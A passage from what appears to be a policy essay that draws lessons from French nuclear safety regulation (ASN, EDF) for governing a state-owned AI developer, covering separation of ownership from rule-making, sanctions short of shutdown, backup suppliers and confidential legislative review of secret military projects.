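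6. The minister who manages the state's shares does not write the safety rules. France broke this rule in 2025, when responsibility for nuclear safety policy moved to a minister under the economy minister. Kalash suggests a separate public fund whose shares carry limited votes or none. Two departments will take longer to agree than one, and the head of government still sits above both.

7. The authority has measures short of a complete stop. For years ASN had no simple way to make delay expensive, and when EDF missed the diesel deadline it moved the deadline. Fines mean little to a developer that the state owns outright. Limits on the number of customers, or on the model's access to other computer systems, would have more effect. But they are hard to monitor, and they give a nervous commissioner an easy alternative to refusing.

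8. Public services keep a substitute ready. In 2013 ASN asked the government for enough spare electricity to cover the loss of about ten reactors, apparently without success. For AI, the substitute could be the previous model or a second supplier. The government would have to pay for capacity that it seldom used and test regularly that the switch worked.

A secret military project could follow all of these lessons except the fourth. A small group of legislators with security clearance would have to read the findings in place of the public, and they would need technical advisers who did not work for the project.
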